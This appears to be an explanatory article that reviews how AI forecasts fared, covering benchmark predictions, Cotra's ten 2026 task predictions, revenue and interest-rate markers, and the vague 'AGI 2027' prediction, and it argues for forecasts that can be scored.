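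Benchmark scores had also risen faster than forecast several years earlier. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters expected scores by June 2022 of 12.7% on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions, and 57.1% on MMLU. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported actual scores of 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters had not expected 50% on MATH until 2025. But progress was slower than expected on another of the benchmarks, which tests whether image classifiers can correctly label images deliberately altered to fool them.

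The AI 2027 scenario, a very aggressive forecast, has run ahead of actual progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, at which a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. By Todd's account, the overall pace has since been 70–90% of the scenario's, which still makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

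### Ten predictions about tasks

Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 pair a task about 80% likely with one about 20% likely. They cover more practical work than the benchmarks do. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives Cotra's verdicts on them as of 13 August.

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not met |
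| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival standard: not met |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably met | Make an excellent text game: not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: met | Write a paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

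Cotra concluded that AI was completing the tasks 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. The number of completed tasks alone suggests a smaller lead. If each task had a constant monthly chance of success, Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete between three and four of the ten by mid-August. It had completed three, or four counting the mathematics paper. Since models improve during the year, more of the successes should come later, so this count is slightly ahead of schedule. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a rate of progress.

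The verdict was ambiguous because of the prediction's wording. AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by then, but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and considered the prediction beaten "in spirit", but a stricter judge would have said the marker had not been met.

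Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable at first counted the four-minute film as done, and several companies seemed to offer such a product. But when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. A judge should therefore ask to see the finished work. The Pokémon verdict was partly an estimate. Fable finished one game in about 50 hours, which Cotra judged to be close to a child's time, but nobody had timed a group of ten-year-olds.

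The unmet predictions suggest that AI succeeds first at tasks that are easy to specify. A mathematical olympiad has a marking scheme, while planning a wedding means dealing with changing catering prices and guests who don't reply. Cotra points out that the ten tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Tasks drawn at random from people's working weeks would probably have produced fewer early successes.

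### Adoption and economic markers

The forecasts that have come due support the common view that AI passes tests sooner than people expect, but not that it changes the economy later than they expect. Use of AI at work was higher than most forecasters had predicted, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' figure five months early. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

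Some forecasts of adoption were too early. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in 2025 that a big retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents within a year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this as a miss. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, also looks too high.

Revenue forecasts were off by much less time than benchmark forecasts, partly because revenue was growing so fast. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the two companies' combined annualised revenue as about $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion by late summer. Revenue therefore doubled roughly every four and a half months, so a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two would have been only four or five months out.

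Economic markers have arrived later than the test scores, as most forecasters expected, but that does not mean they are behind forecast. Forecasts of large economic effects mostly concern the 2030s and beyond, so it is too soon to know whether those effects will come earlier or later than predicted. Revenue from selling AI is a poor measure of these effects, because a firm may pay for AI long before its output per worker rises.

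Halperin proposes real interest rates (rates after inflation) as a marker, because they should rise before growth does if investors expect much faster growth. The rise should be roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. If transformative AI means a tenfold acceleration, growth might go from 2% to 20% a year, which would add about 18 points to real rates. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only part of this to spending on AI.

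Astra's release barely moved interest rates. Halperin also cites research by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests investors were disappointed, but also told Roytburg that fear of AI could lower yields by sending investors into government bonds, so the reason for a fall can be unclear. Interest rates are useful for measuring what investors believe, but they can't show whether a model has reached a given level of ability.

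### "AGI 2027"

One of the State of AI Report's nine predictions for the coming year reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The others are much more specific, such as the prediction that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the model. State of AI Report (2026) describes its yearly predictions as falsifiable, but Benaich's introduction to the latest edition doesn't explain "AGI 2027."

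At the start of 2026, Marcus predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He and Benaich could both claim success at the end of 2027, despite their apparently contradictory forecasts, if Benaich used Huang's March definition and Marcus used the ten tasks. Even the ten tasks leave room for argument, since Marcus's own count for the end of 2025 was that no system had done more than four, "or maybe any".

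The probability of "AGI 2027" depends heavily on how AGI is defined, which the phrase leaves out. In October, Metaculus members gave weakly general AI a slightly better than 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and general AI less than a 25% chance. LEAP's experts gave its version of AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

The deadline is also unclear, because the State of AI Report grades its predictions in the following year's edition, which may come out before 2027 ends. The 2026 edition, for example, went to press before anyone had voted in the November elections, so it gave half credit to a prediction about the effect of data centres on them.

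Vague wording has also affected earlier grades. A prediction that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery received half credit because people disagreed about how important the candidate discoveries were. By contrast, the prediction that an AI-generated paper would be accepted "at a major ML conference or workshop" was easy to grade, and it counted as correct only because it included workshops.

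Many forecasters grade their own predictions, which makes vague wording more tempting. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay about the approach of AGI, guards against this by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Readers can then object before the result is known.

Benaich could make "AGI 2027" scoreable by replacing it with something like this:

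"By 31 December 2027, a single AI system on public sale will complete at least 80% of the Remote Labor Index's projects to the standard of the original freelancers. The benchmark's human evaluators must publish the result by 31 March 2028, and we will grade the prediction after that date. We give this prediction a 40% probability."

The 80% threshold and the 40% probability are invented, and many people would say freelance projects are too narrow to represent AGI. They could propose a different test, but they would no longer be arguing about what the prediction meant.

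The probability matters because you can't tell from a list of hits and misses how confident the forecaster was. The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties. If a forecaster had given a probability of 40%, the squared error would be 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it didn't, and readers could compare that score with the score of a forecaster who had said 10% or 90%.
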